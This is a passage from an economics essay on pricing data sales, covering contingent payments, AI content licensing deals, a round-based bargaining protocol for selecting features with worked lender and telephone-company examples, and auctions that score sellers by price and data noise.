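The rule needs only a measured gain in points, so the lender doesn't have to reveal what a point is worth to it. An equal split of the profit would require the telephone company to know that figure, and the lender would want to understate it. But a single rate per point can't suit every buyer. A smaller lender that earns $5,000 per point would lose $28,000 on a gain of six points, so it would refuse these terms. Cui and colleagues assume the buyer's utility rate is always higher than the payment rate, and leave the firms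 to negotiate all three terms in rounds.

### Who bears the loss

We can compare this rule with a fixed price of $30,000 and with an equal split of the gain's value, when the gain is equally likely to be six points or zero.

| Contract | Payment at 6 points | Payment at 0 points | Average payment | Lender's result at 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | Loses $30,000 |
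| Floor, rate and cap | $58,000 | $10,000 | $34,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| Equal share | $60,000 | $0 | $30,000 | Breaks even |

The lender bears all the risk under a fixed price, and can lose only a third as much under Cui and colleagues' rule. Under an equal share, the lender can't lose money, but the telephone company can. If preparing the records costs $10,000 and they prove useless, the telephone company loses that amount. The rule's base payment would cover this cost exactly. The rule pays somewhat more on average than the other two contracts, but lowering the rate to about $6,667 per point would bring its average down to $30,000.

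Shifting the risk can make both firms better off. Suppose the lender counts a dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained, and preparation costs nothing. The lender then values a deal at a fixed price P at 60,000 − 1.5P, so Nash's formula gives a price of $20,000. Under an equal share, the lender is just as satisfied as it would be at that price because it cannot lose money, and the telephone company earns $30,000 on average instead of $20,000.

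Payment by results works if the telephone company can bear the uncertainty. A company that sells to fifty lenders can accept it more easily than one with a single customer and wages to pay, because its good and bad results will roughly balance out.

A contingent payment also lets the firms make a deal when they disagree about the odds. Suppose the telephone company thinks there is an 80% chance of six points and wants half the expected value, $48,000. The lender puts the chance at 30% and won't pay more than $36,000. They can't agree on a fixed price, but both can accept an equal split of the actual value. The telephone company expects to receive $48,000, while the lender expects to pay $18,000 and keep the same amount.

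With *payment per use*, the lender pays each time it looks up an applicant. This also limits its loss, because it can stop if the records prove useless in a trial. Joint prediction makes the lookups easy to count, since every one passes through the telephone company's computers.

However, a fee for each lookup discourages uses that would cost the seller almost nothing to supply. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants. For 20,000 borderline cases the phone records are worth $5 each, and for the other 80,000 they are worth 25 cents each. At $2.50 per lookup, the lender checks only the borderline cases, paying $50,000 and forgoing $20,000 worth of value from the rest. A fixed fee for unlimited lookups would avoid this waste but leave the lender with the risk.

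### Which sellers accept payment by results

Under a fixed price, a telephone company with bad records is happy to sell them as good ones. This is why clean records went unsold in the earlier example, where they were worth $100,000 and had a reserve price of $70,000, while bad records were worth $20,000 and had a reserve price of zero.

Suppose the lender instead offers 75% of whatever the records turn out to be worth. A company with clean records receives $75,000 and accepts. One with bad records receives $15,000 and also accepts, but is no longer overpaid. The lender keeps an average of $15,000. Together, the lender and the company gain the full $25,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 to which Akerlof's problem had reduced it.

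Suppose another company has worthless records that would cost $5,000 to prepare. It would sell them for a fixed price, but under the 75% share it would lose the $5,000, so it would not sell. A base payment of $10,000 would make selling profitable again. Because a base payment that protects an honest seller from a disappointing result can also attract a seller that expects one, the lender should set it no higher than an honest seller's costs.

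The share solves the problem because the firms settle the payment only after they have seen the result. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows that an efficient procedure exists even when one side's information affects the other's value, if the procedure first decides who gets the goods, then lets the participants observe their own payoffs, and only then sets the payments. Earlier work had found that no procedure could guarantee an efficient outcome in this setting, but it assumed that the participants never observe what the outcome is worth to them before the final payments.

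In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) apply Mezzetti's procedure to one buyer and one seller. They note that it always makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, produces the efficient trade and needs no outside money. The procedure can't guarantee that both sides will want to take part, because if each side's value depends only on what it already knows, observing the outcome adds nothing and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

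The lender can also offer a choice of contracts and learn from which one the telephone company picks. Kong, Perrigne and Vuong (2022) describe a 1987 theory of menus in which a higher advance payment comes with a lower payment by results. For example, the lender could offer either $20,000 in advance or $12,000 per point. A company that sees an 80% chance of six points expects $57,600 from the second contract and chooses it, while one that sees a 20% chance expects only $14,400 and takes the advance. If both estimates are sound, the lender makes a profit on average whichever contract the company picks. But the theory assumes that each participant has only one piece of private information. A company might also take the advance because it needs the money soon, and the lender would then misread its choice.

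### When the buyers hold the secrets

Contingent payments can also help a seller that doesn't know what its data are worth to different buyers. Hansen (1985), in *Auctions with contingent payments*, first studied this use of them in auctions. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Bidding with Securities*, give an example based on that work.

Two bidders compete for a project that needs an investment of $1 million. Alice expects it to bring in $4 million, and Bob expects $3 million. In a cash auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bids their expected profit, so Alice wins and pays Bob's bid of $2 million. If they instead bid a share of the revenue, Alice offers three-quarters and Bob two-thirds. Alice wins again and pays two-thirds of her revenue, which she expects to be $2.67 million.

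Her profit falls from $1 million to $0.33 million. This profit is an *information rent*, money she earns because only she knows what the project is worth to her. A share reduces the rent because a bidder with a more valuable project pays more for the same bid.

DeMarzo and colleagues extend this result to other forms of payment. In one example, two bidders compete for a project that requires an investment of 100 and has an expected profit anywhere from 20 to 110. If the seller could capture all of the winner's expected profit, it would earn 80 on average. It earns 50 from a cash auction, 58.65 from a share of the revenue, and about 74.5 from a call option, which gives it everything above a threshold. In general, the seller earns more from a "steeper" payment, one that rises faster with the winner's true value.

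A payment per point captures only part of this advantage. A lender whose model gains more from the phone records pays more, but two lenders with the same gain pay the same even if one earns ten times as much per point. To reduce the rent a lender earns by keeping its utility rate secret, the payment would have to depend on the lender's profit, which is much harder for an outsider to measure. A floor and a cap also make the payment vary less with the gain.

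DeMarzo and colleagues find that if the seller doesn't specify the form of payment, bidders will offer cash, the form that earns the seller least. A bidder with a valuable project prefers cash because the amount it pays doesn't rise with the project's success. A telephone company that wants a share should therefore say so before it invites offers.

A large share can, however, discourage the buyer from using what it has bought. In several auctions of US oil leases, bidders promised such high royalties that developing the fields was no longer profitable for them, and the government received almost nothing. Suppose the lender must spend $40,000 on new software and training before it can use its improved model, and the records are worth $120,000. If three-quarters of that goes to the telephone company, the lender keeps $30,000, which is less than it must spend, so it won't use the model. If the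 telephone company takes only half, the lender keeps $60,000 and goes ahead, and the telephone company earns $60,000 instead of nothing.

The form of payment also affects the seller's effort. A telephone company gains from keeping its records up to date if it earns a share, but not if it has already collected a fixed price.

Steep payments can also select the wrong buyer. A comment published under the same title, *Bidding with Securities* (2009), reverses DeMarzo and colleagues' ranking by assuming that projects with higher returns need larger investments. Suppose Alice must invest $3 million to bring in $4.5 million, while Bob can invest $1 million to bring in $2 million. Alice's project is more profitable, so she wins a cash auction and pays $1 million. In an auction for shares of revenue, she can afford to offer only a third, while Bob can offer half. Bob wins and pays a third of his $2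 million, or $0.67 million. The seller earns less, and the less profitable project goes ahead. A telephone company runs the same risk when choosing between a large lender that would have to rebuild its systems and a small one that could use the records immediately.

### How AI companies pay for content

AI companies that license articles and pictures have moved from flat fees toward payment per use. The first deals, in 2023 and 2024, mainly paid flat annual fees for training data, according to Quartz (2026). Shutterstock, which licenses photographs, had deals worth $25 million to $50 million each. Some contracts combined the two methods. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* describes a deal in which Microsoft agreed to pay the academic publisher Taylor & Francis more than $10 million upfront, plus recurring payments through 2027. OpenAI's deal with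 the German publisher Axel Springer combined a single payment for training with variable fees.

Some publishers still license their work for a flat fee. In May 2025, *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for summaries and for training, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. Everything-PR's *AI licensing tracker*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the price as $20 million to $25 million a year. The magazine publisher People Inc. has a lump-sum deal with OpenAI and a pay-per-use deal with Microsoft, from November 2025. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, was happy with either kind, calling the first "all you can eat" and the second "a la carte".

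The number of deals for live access, in which an AI system looks up current articles to answer a question, has grown quickly. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 2 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. One reason is that AI companies have already trained on large amounts of published material, so many publishers now negotiate over continuing access, as Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) explains. Live access is also easier to meter than training. A company can count how often its system retrieves an article, but can't easily tell how much the article improved a model trained on millions of others. Perplexity, an AI search company, pays publishers each time it uses their licensed content in an answer, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026).

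In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to take a license from the Internet Licensing Collective, which represents many publishers. Yahoo pays a single fee tied to revenue, as Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, though neither side has disclosed the amount. The collective divides the money according to how Yahoo uses each publisher's work. An article used only to check a fact may earn less than one used in other ways, and credit to the publisher also affects the payment, according to Deck (2026), in Nieman Lab's summary of the same story. Doug Leeds, a founder of the collective, argues that a fee tied to revenue lets new companies enter the market. Such a fee would also let in a small lender that can't afford the fixed price a large one would pay.

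Google has come closest to paying for results. In a pilot program, it pays publishers when their content "significantly" contributes to an AI answer, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). But Google decides what counts as significant, and publishers see only a monthly total, with no explanation of how Google calculated it. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) describes a similar problem for publishers with private contracts, who negotiate without knowing how often AI companies use their work or how much money it earns.

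Publishers still accept such contracts. In late November 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year agreement. None of these deals pays for a measured improvement in a model. The lender and the telephone company are better placed to do that because they can measure the gain from the phone records directly, but they would still need a way to stop the lender from reporting a false gain.

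### Exclusive rights and analysis services

The price also depends on whether the lender's rivals can buy the same records. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, uses Nash bargaining to compare exclusive and nonexclusive sales. It finds that a seller may prefer an exclusive contract even when it reduces the total value of the data.

A seller can earn more from an exclusive contract even when selling to both buyers would create more value. Suppose the phone records are worth $120,000 to either of two competing lenders if the other doesn't have them, and $70,000 to each if both do. Selling to both creates $140,000 in value, and if the telephone company splits that equally with each lender, it earns $70,000. Suppose instead that it offers exclusive rights to one lender. If those talks fail, it can sell exclusive rights to the other for half of $120,000,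 or $60,000. The first lender therefore has to pay that $60,000 plus half of the remaining $60,000, or $90,000. The telephone company earns $20,000 more than it would by selling to both, because the lenders compete for a single contract.

Nonexclusive contracts need a ban on resale, since the price collapses once one buyer can resell the information. Ali and colleagues show that even the first sale is at risk, because each buyer may prefer to wait for the lower price. The seller can prevent this by choosing one buyer and refusing to deal with the others until that one has paid.

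The telephone company must also decide whether to sell the records alone or together with analysis, such as a credit score. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* finds that selling the two together can be best for the seller even if an outside consultant would analyze the records better. Suppose the records are useless without analysis, worth $120,000 with a consultant's model and $100,000 with the telephone company's own. A lender that has already bought the records must still bargain with the consultant, who takes half of the $120,000. The records are therefore worth $60,000 to the lender when it bargains with the telephone company, which gets half of that, $30,000. If the telephone company sells its own analysis with the records, it gets half of $100,000, or $50,000.

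The lender might do better by negotiating with both at once. If all three split the $120,000 equally, the lender gets $40,000 instead of the $30,000 it would keep after separate talks. The study warns that the consultant may then also take part of the value that the data have on their own. Suppose the lender could earn $60,000 from the records without help. In separate talks, the consultant could claim only half of the additional $60,000, or $30,000, but an equal three-way split would still give the consultant $40,000.

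According to the study, sellers with strong bargaining power are more likely to benefit from selling data alone, while weaker sellers gain from adding analysis or selling to several buyers.

Exclusive rights also make a base payment more important. If a lender owes only a share of the results, it can sign an exclusive contract, leave the records unused to keep them from its rivals, and pay nothing. A telephone company that gives up $60,000 from another lender should therefore ask for a base payment of at least that much, or for the right to sell elsewhere if the first lender doesn't use the records.

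## Negotiating feature by feature in rounds

A contract that pays by results needs a rate, a base payment, a cap and a list of the features it covers. In 2025, at the data engineering conference ICDE, Cui and colleagues proposed settling all four in one negotiation. The buyer names its terms, the seller answers with a bundle of features, and the two train a model to see how much the bundle helps. If it helps less than the buyer wanted, the buyer tries again with better terms.

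### The rules of a round

Each round has three steps.

1. **Quote.** The buyer names a payment rate p, a base payment P₀ and a cap Pₕ.
2. **Offer.** The seller sets aside every bundle whose reserve price is above the quote in either part, the rate or the base. From the rest, it offers the one whose gain comes closest to (Pₕ − P₀)/p without exceeding it.
3. **Training.** The firms train a model on that bundle and measure the gain.

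The buyer goes first because it knows its own budget and utility rate. The ratio in step 2 is the gain at which the payment reaches the cap, so the seller also learns the buyer's target gain from the quote.

In the basic version, both firms know the gain from every bundle before they start bargaining, perhaps because a trading platform has trained a model on each one. The buyer sees only a list of gains, without the features behind them. The seller keeps its reserve prices secret. Cui and colleagues also assume that the seller supplies genuine features and that the buyer reports the gain honestly.

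| Result of the round | Who ends the talks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every bundle has a reserve price above the quote | The seller | No deal |
| The gain is below P₀/(u − p), so the buyer would lose money | The buyer | No deal |
| The gain is within a small tolerance of the target | Either side | A deal on the quoted terms |
| The gain is profitable but falls short of the target | Nobody | The buyer makes a higher quote |

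For its next quote, the buyer keeps the same target and draws a random set of higher quotes within its budget. It picks the one with the lowest cap, because it will pay the cap if it reaches the target. Cui and colleagues admit that this search is inefficient and suggest that software could learn to make better quotes.

The talks succeed when the target and the actual gain coincide:

(Pₕ − P₀) / p = ΔG

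The buyer can limit itself to quotes that satisfy the equation because, for every quote that achieves a given gain, one of these does just as well. Suppose a quote with a higher cap has brought the buyer a bundle with a gain of ΔG, for which it owes P₀ + pΔG. If the buyer had set the cap at exactly that amount, the same bundles would have met the quote, and the seller would have chosen the same one for the same payment.

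Cui and colleagues overstate the result when they call it an equilibrium that optimizes both sides' objectives. The proof shows how high to set the cap once the buyer has chosen a gain, a rate and a base payment. It doesn't show which gain to aim for, or that a series of rising quotes will end at the best deal for either firm. A high cap would also bring the same bundle at the same price, so the main advantage of an exact cap is that both firms can tell when to stop negotiating.

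### Two rounds with the telephone company

Suppose the telephone company has these reserve prices, which the lender doesn't know.

| Bundle | Gain | Lowest rate per point | Lowest base payment | Lowest total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 5 points | $6,000 | $8,000 | $38,000 |
| Location | 2 points | $3,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| Both | 6 points | $9,000 | $12,000 | $66,000 |

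The lender wants all six points. It first quotes the terms from the earlier example, a rate of $8,000 per point, a base of $10,000 and a cap of $58,000. These terms set the target at ($58,000 − $10,000) / $8,000 = 6 points. The pair is too expensive for the company to offer at that rate, so it offers payment history. As before, five points would cost the lender $50,000 and leave it a profit of $50,000.

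The gain is one point short of the six-point target, so the lender quotes again, with a rate of $9,000, a base of $12,000 and a cap of $66,000. The company can now offer both kinds of record. The lender pays $66,000 for a gain worth $120,000 and keeps $54,000, which is $4,000 more than it would have kept after the first round. If the second round costs the lender more than that extra $4,000, it should have stopped after the first.

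If the company breaks even at its reserve prices, it makes $12,000 from the first-round deal and nothing from the second. The two firms' combined profit falls from $62,000 to $54,000, because location data add $20,000 to the value of the deal but raise the company's reserve price by $28,000.

The protocol doesn't account for this because the seller in the model wants the highest payment and uses its reserve prices only to rule out bundles. A company that also counted its costs would answer the second quote with payment history again and receive $57,000, $19,000 above its minimum. Cui and colleagues argue that a seller has no motive to offer an inferior bundle because its payment rises with the gain. That is true only if the better bundle adds more to the payment than to the seller's costs, and only up to the cap.

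A seller can also hold back data to get a better price. In the first round, the company could offer only location. The two-point gain would earn the lender $14,000, so the lender would continue and raise its quote. The company could then sell payment history for $57,000 instead of $50,000. The rule that ends the talks when the buyer would lose money is meant to prevent such delay, but in the first round it applies only to gains below 0.83 points.

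The lender's stopping rule can also hurt it. If it had opened with a rate of $6,000, a base of $8,000 and a cap of $44,000, it would have got payment history for $38,000 and kept $62,000. But the gain would have been one point short of the target, so under the rule the lender would have continued to the $54,000 deal. The lender should remember its best result and never quote a cap that would leave it with less. If it can already keep $62,000, it should offer no more than $58,000 for six points. The company must also agree to keep earlier terms open, which the protocol doesn't require.

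Opening low is also risky. If the lender starts with a rate of $2,000 and a base of $4,000, no bundle meets the quote and the talks end immediately, although a deal could have earned the firms a combined $62,000. The firms could avoid this by agreeing that a first refusal doesn't end the negotiation.

Cui and colleagues further assume that each firm knows the other's objective. If this includes the lender's utility rate, which they elsewhere treat as a business secret, the company learns what the lender most wants to hide. A company that knew six points were worth $120,000 to the lender could pretend to have a higher reserve price. Even if the lender keeps the rate secret, the company learns from each higher quote that the lender was willing to pay more than it had offered before.

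### When another round costs too much

Each round takes computing and staff time, and a platform may charge for it. Cui and colleagues therefore add a rule for accepting a bundle that falls short of the target. If c is the extra cost of another round, and leaving aside a small tolerance, the buyer accepts when

uΔG − (P₀ + pΔG) ≥ u(Pₕ − P₀)/p − Pₕ − c

The left side is the buyer's profit from the current bundle, and the right side is the profit it would make in the next round if it reached the target without raising its cap. Since the next quote will be higher, the right side is the most the buyer could make then.

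After the first round, the lender compares $50,000 with $120,000 − $58,000 − c, where c is the cost of another round. It stops only if c is at least $12,000, although another round would raise its profit by only $4,000 before that cost. If the round cost $8,000, the lender would continue under the rule and lose $4,000. A buyer following the rule stops only when another round is certain to be a waste.

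Under the seller's rule, the seller accepts the current payment if it is at least the lowest payment it would take for the target bundle minus the cost of another round. The telephone company can have $50,000 now and would take no less than $66,000 for the target bundle, so it would settle for the first deal if another round cost it $16,000 or more. This rule, too, leaves out what the company would spend on supplying the extra records.

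### What the experiments found

Cui and colleagues tested the protocol in their simulated deals on the Titanic, credit and Adult data, repeating each negotiation 100 times. Two tables in their preprint contain labeling errors. The table on bargaining costs swaps the buyer's profit and payment. On the Titanic data, a base of 1.33 plus a rate of 9.22 on a gain of 17% gives a payment of about 2.9, but the table lists 2.93 as the profit and 170 as the payment. In the table on unknown gains, three row labels are misplaced, which makes the cap appear lower than the base payment. With the labels corrected, the results for known gains fit the payment rule.

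The experiments compared this strategy with two simpler ones. In "Increase Price", the buyer raises its quote arbitrarily instead of following the equation. In "Random Bundle", the seller offers any bundle that the quote covers. The full strategy earned the buyer more and reached larger gains than either alternative, and it led to agreement sooner than "Increase Price" did. Random bundles mostly ended the talks early, because the seller eventually offered one on which the buyer would lose money.

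The experiments show that two firms do better when both follow the protocol than when one acts at random, which is a weak baseline. They don't compare the protocol with setting a single price for all the features, the usual practice it is meant to replace, so they don't show that negotiating in rounds is better.

Selling data feature by feature may not always earn the seller more than selling it whole. In *Selling Training Data*, Huang, Zhao and Zhong (2024) study a theoretical model of a seller that can offer different datasets at different prices to buyers whose own data it can't see. They find conditions under which the seller earns most by offering only the full dataset at one price.

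In one example, an AI company has a safety filter that wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless responses and misses 40 of every 100 harmful ones, so it is right 70% of the time. Perfect accuracy is worth 1 to the company. The seller offers a partial dataset, designed for another kind of buyer, that corrects every missed harmful response and 55% of the false alarms, at a price of 0.26. If the company uses it as intended, its accuracy rises to 95.5%. But if it first changes its filter to flag nothing, its only mistakes are missed harmful responses, which the dataset corrects, and it reaches 100%. Because buyers can adapt in this way, the seller does best by charging everybody 0.30 for the full dataset. If they couldn't, it could earn 0.31 from tailored datasets.

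Huang and colleagues assume that the seller can supply any dataset at no cost and that everybody knows what each one does. The telephone company's position is different because including location data raises its minimum price by more than the data are worth to the lender. Negotiating over individual features makes most sense when some are expensive to supply. If they all cost almost nothing, one price for everything may work as well and avoid the cost of negotiating.

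The experiments on bargaining costs show how expensive bargaining can be, even when the gains are known. These are the results for the random forest when costs rose steadily with each round. The amounts are not in any currency.

| Data | Cost per round to each side | Gain | Buyer's profit before costs | Buyer's total cost | Profit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0 | 0.55% | 4.06 | 0 | 4.06 |
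| Credit | 0.01 | 0.53% | 3.92 | 0.33 | 3.59 |
| Credit | 0.10 | 0.47% | 3.47 | 0.93 | 2.54 |
| Adult | 0 | 3.01% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 2.90% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Adult | 0.10 | 2.10% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The firms settled for smaller gains when rounds cost more. Even so, the buyer in the Adult results kept more when the cost per round was higher. It kept 0.22 after about 39 rounds at 0.01 each, but 0.42 when a round cost 0.10 and the firms stopped after one. Each cheap round looked worth trying because the rule assumes the best possible result, but together they used up most of the profit.

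The seller could have lost money on the Titanic data. At 1 per round, the talks cost 23.5 in total, while the seller received about 2.8. For the other two datasets, Cui and colleagues charged each side a tenth of the total, but they don't mention doing so for Titanic. Their cost rules let a firm accept a bundle early, but don't let it walk away when the talks become too expensive.

The tolerance also affects the outcome. When the firms accepted any Titanic gain within one percentage point of the target, rather than a tenth of a point, the average gain fell from 17.3% to 16.5% and the buyer's profit fell from 170 to about 163.

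### Bargaining when nobody knows the gain

The basic version requires somebody to measure every bundle first, which is impractical when the seller has many features. Cui and colleagues therefore designed a second version in which the firms learn about the gains as they bargain.

Each firm trains a small neural network to predict gains. The seller's network predicts the gain from a given bundle. The buyer doesn't know what is in the bundles, so its network predicts the gain from a given quote. In effect, the buyer's network learns how the seller responds to different terms.

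The networks need examples, and the only way to get one is to bargain and train a model. For the first 100 rounds, the firms therefore explore, and neither may close a deal or walk away. In each round:

1. The buyer draws up many quotes that satisfy the equation and predicts the gain from each. It drops those that it expects to miss their target and makes the most profitable of the rest. If none is left, it makes the quote that looks most profitable anyway.
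2. The seller predicts the gain from each bundle that the quote covers and offers the one it expects to come closest to the target.
3. The firms train a model on the bundle, and both use the measured gain to improve their predictions.

After round 100, both sides follow stopping rules like the earlier ones. The seller relies on its predictions and the buyer on the measured gain. If the target is higher than anything the seller expects to deliver, the seller offers its best bundle and accepts the deal. If the target is lower than all its predictions, it offers its weakest bundle. A buyer that doesn't know what is possible should therefore aim too high rather than too low. If the lender raised the cap in its first quote to $90,000, it would be aiming for ten points and would still get payment history for $50,000. With a cap of $18,000, it would be aiming for one point and would get only location.

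Cui and colleagues report that, measured by the buyer's average profit, bargaining with unknown gains is effective and "comparable" to bargaining with known gains in most cases.

| Data and model | Gains known | Gains unknown | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, random forest | 170.0 | 117.8 | 69% |
| Titanic, neural network | 210.2 | 144.5 | 69% |
| Credit, random forest | 4.06 | 2.03 | 50% |
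| Credit, neural network | 14.72 | 7.41 | 50% |
| Adult, random forest | 0.63 | 0.33 | 52% |
| Adult, neural network | 1.50 | 1.36 | 91% |

Only the last result can fairly be called "comparable". In three of the six cases, the buyer lost about half its profit. The sellers also earned less. On the credit data with the random forest, the average payment fell from 1.42 to 0.64.

On the Titanic data, the buyer's profit varied so much between runs that a lender negotiating only once couldn't count on getting the average. When the gains were unknown, the standard deviation was 47 with the random forest and 94 with the neural network, compared with less than 0.1 for both when the gains were known. The researchers still describe the results as stable because none of the 100 runs ended without a deal.

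Some of these figures can't be right. On the credit data with the random forest, the average base payment is 1.41 but the average total payment is 0.64, although the buyer always owes at least the base. The table is good evidence that not knowing the gains causes a large loss, but its exact size is uncertain.

The profits also leave out the cost of exploring. At 0.01 per round, the lower of the two costs in the earlier test, 100 rounds would cost each side 1.0. On the credit data, that is about half of the buyer's remaining profit of 2.03 and more than the whole payment to the seller. The networks' errors fell fastest in the first 20 to 30 rounds, so the firms might save money by exploring for fewer rounds.

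The proof doesn't cover this version because it assumes the seller knows which bundle comes closest to the target, and a seller with poor predictions may choose the wrong one. Cui and colleagues warn that the two networks may not converge, because each is learning about a partner whose behavior is still changing. The errors fell in their experiments, but both firms followed the instructions.

A less cooperative seller could take advantage of the exploration. Suppose the telephone company answers every low quote with location data and every high quote with payment history. The lender's network will learn that good records require a high quote, even if the company would have sold them for less. The lender can't walk away during these rounds, and it can't tell whether the company's reserve price is really high or the company is pretending.

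Two kinds of record make only three bundles, so the lender and the telephone company can train three models, write down the gains and then exchange quotes without further training. They don't need 100 exploratory rounds or neural networks, because predicting gains is useful only when there are too many bundles to test.

### How much a buyer gains by learning during the talks

A lender that learns about the records while it bargains may gain nothing from being able to negotiate, even if it expects to use bad news to push the price down. *Bargaining and News* (Daley and Green, 2020) shows this for a buyer who makes one offer after another to a seller. The seller knows whether what it is selling is good or bad, and both sides see news about the quality arrive gradually. Delay costs both of them money.

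The difficulty arises when the seller of a good item wants more for it than a bad item is worth to the buyer. In the earlier example, the lender valued clean billing records at $100,000 and bad ones at $20,000, while the seller's reserve prices were $70,000 for clean records and zero for bad ones.

Daley and Green prove that their model has only one equilibrium in which the buyer's offers depend on its current estimate of the quality. When the buyer is confident enough that the item is good, it offers the good seller's reserve price, and either kind of seller accepts. Until then, it makes lower offers that only a bad seller would take. The odds it needs before it makes the high offer are

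(K_H − V_L) / (V_H − K_H) × u₁ / (u₁ − 1), where u₁ = ½(1 + √(1 + 8r/φ²))

V_H and V_L are the values of a good and a bad item to the buyer, and K_H is the good seller's reserve price. The discount rate r measures how quickly a deal loses value when it is delayed, and φ measures how informative the news is. If φ² equals r, then u₁ is 2, and the lender offers $70,000 once it believes the odds that the records are clean are at least 50/30 × 2, or ten to three, a probability of about 77%.

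If the lender initially thinks the records are equally likely to be clean or bad, Daley and Green's formulas give an opening offer of $24,500. Only a company with bad records would accept, and the lender would then lose $4,500. The lender makes such offers because a refusal is a sign that the records are clean. On average, the value of what it learns from refusals exactly equals its losses from acceptances. Its expected profit is $2,250, the same as if the price were fixed at $70,000 and it could only choose when to buy. Only a company with bad records gains from the haggling.

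The lender does badly because it can't commit itself to a low price. If it could make a single final offer of slightly more than zero, a company with bad records would accept. The lender would then earn nearly $20,000 half the time, or almost $10,000 on average. But if it can make another offer after a refusal, it will be tempted to raise the price, and a company that expects this will wait. The lender can therefore do better with a firm limit on the number of rounds than with the freedom to keep negotiating.

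As in Akerlof's market, the problem disappears if clean records have a low enough reserve price. If that price were $10,000, the lender would offer it immediately and either kind of company would accept, however informative the news is.

The model differs from a negotiation over features in two ways. Its seller knows the quality, whereas neither the lender nor the telephone company knows the gain. Its news also arrives gradually, whereas training a model reveals the gain from a bundle all at once. Daley and Green also consider occasional news that reveals the quality completely, which gives the buyer real bargaining power. If such news arrives at an average rate of λ and the lender is almost certain that the records are bad, the lender pays about r/(r + λ) of their value. With λ three times r, it would buy the $20,000 records for about $5,000, because the company knows that the truth is likely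 to come out soon. A lender with a trial already scheduled is in a similar position.

Holding firm is still difficult under Cui and colleagues' protocol. A buyer that follows it raises its quote whenever the gain is profitable but too small, so a seller that knows this can wait for a higher quote.

Daley and Green also examine a buyer that must keep paying while it investigates. It offers the full price sooner if the news is good and gives up if the news is bad. The protocol would benefit from a similar option to give up, which would have let the Titanic seller leave before its costs exceeded the most it could earn.

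People don't bargain exactly as the theory predicts. In *Waiting for the Right Offer*, Ding and Lehrer had people play Daley and Green's game in a laboratory. News about quality didn't make the bargaining more efficient, but it made buyers less likely to lose money on low-quality goods. Buyers waited for a good deal of positive news before raising their offers substantially, while sellers were less attentive to the news and waited for an offer they found acceptable. For a cautious lender, the main benefit of learning during the talks may be avoiding a bad purchase rather than getting a lower price.

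### Reducing the number of trainings

Later research has made it easier to measure what data are worth in vertical federated learning, which could shorten the exploration. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *PS-MI*, value the data of several parties without revealing the data. Their method compares records with their nearest neighbors, checks several combinations of parties at once and stops early where it can. They found it more accurate than five earlier methods and up to 592 times faster. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning*, offer FedValue, a private method they describe as model-free.

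Both methods value each supplier's data as a whole. A telephone company with many features could adapt them by treating each bundle of features as a separate supplier, ranking the bundles, and training models only on the most promising few. The firms would still have to train on the bundle they finally choose, because the payment depends on the gain in the lender's own model, which a general score of the data's value can't measure.

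Cheaper measurement also wouldn't reveal the secret reserve prices. Even if the firms know that payment history adds five points and the pair six, the lender still has to find out what the company will accept for each. It could ask for a price list covering all three bundles instead of guessing through a series of quotes. If the company listed its reserve prices, the lender would see immediately that payment history alone leaves it $62,000 and the pair $54,000. The company would probably ask for more than its minimum, but it would have to price each bundle before knowing how much the lender would pay.

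## Buying from several competing sellers

A lender has to bargain if only one company can supply the records it wants, but it can hold an auction if several companies can supply something similar.

Suppose an electricity supplier also has bill payment records for the lender's borrowers, and a trial has measured how much each company's records would improve the model. The telephone records add 5 points, and the telephone company won't sell them for less than $38,000. The electricity records add 4 points, and the supplier's minimum is $20,000. Each company names a price without seeing the other's. If both name their minimum, the lender would make a profit of $62,000 with the telephone records or $60,000 with the electricity records. The telephone company wins, and the lender pays it $40,000, which leaves the lender the same $60,000 profit it would have made by accepting the electricity supplier's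 offer.

The lender keeps $60,000, which is $10,000 more than it kept after the first round of bargaining. The telephone company can't get a higher price by asking for more, because its rival's offer determines the price. If it asked for $45,000, it would lose the sale.

An auction like this works only if the lender can compare the offers in money. The companies have to supply records for the same borrowers, and the trial has to measure both gains against the same baseline model with the same metric. The lender also needs to know its utility rate to price the difference between a gain of four points and a gain of five. If it doesn't want the sellers to learn that rate, it can ask an intermediary to compare the offers. The records also have to be substitutes. Two telephone companies with different subscribers are not really competing, because the lender may want both sets of records.

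### Scoring sellers by price and noise

Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, design an auction that also decides how much data to buy. Their buyer wants to estimate a single quantity, such as the average income in a district where a lender plans to open a branch. Each seller has a cost per record, c, and its records have a variance, V, that measures how noisy they are. The average of n records has an expected squared error of V/n, so the buyer wants to minimize

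loss = β × V/n + p × n

where p is the price per record and β, the accuracy weight, is the amount of money one unit of error costs the buyer.

When the buyer already knows each seller's variance, the auction has four steps.

1. Each seller names a price per record.
2. The buyer multiplies each price by the seller's variance, and the lowest score wins. A seller can improve its score equally by halving its price or by having data with half the variance.
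3. The winner receives s₂/V per record, where s₂ is the runner-up's score and V is the winner's own variance. At this price, the winner's score would equal the runner-up's.
4. The buyer purchases n = √β × V/√s₂ records, the quantity that minimizes its loss at that price.

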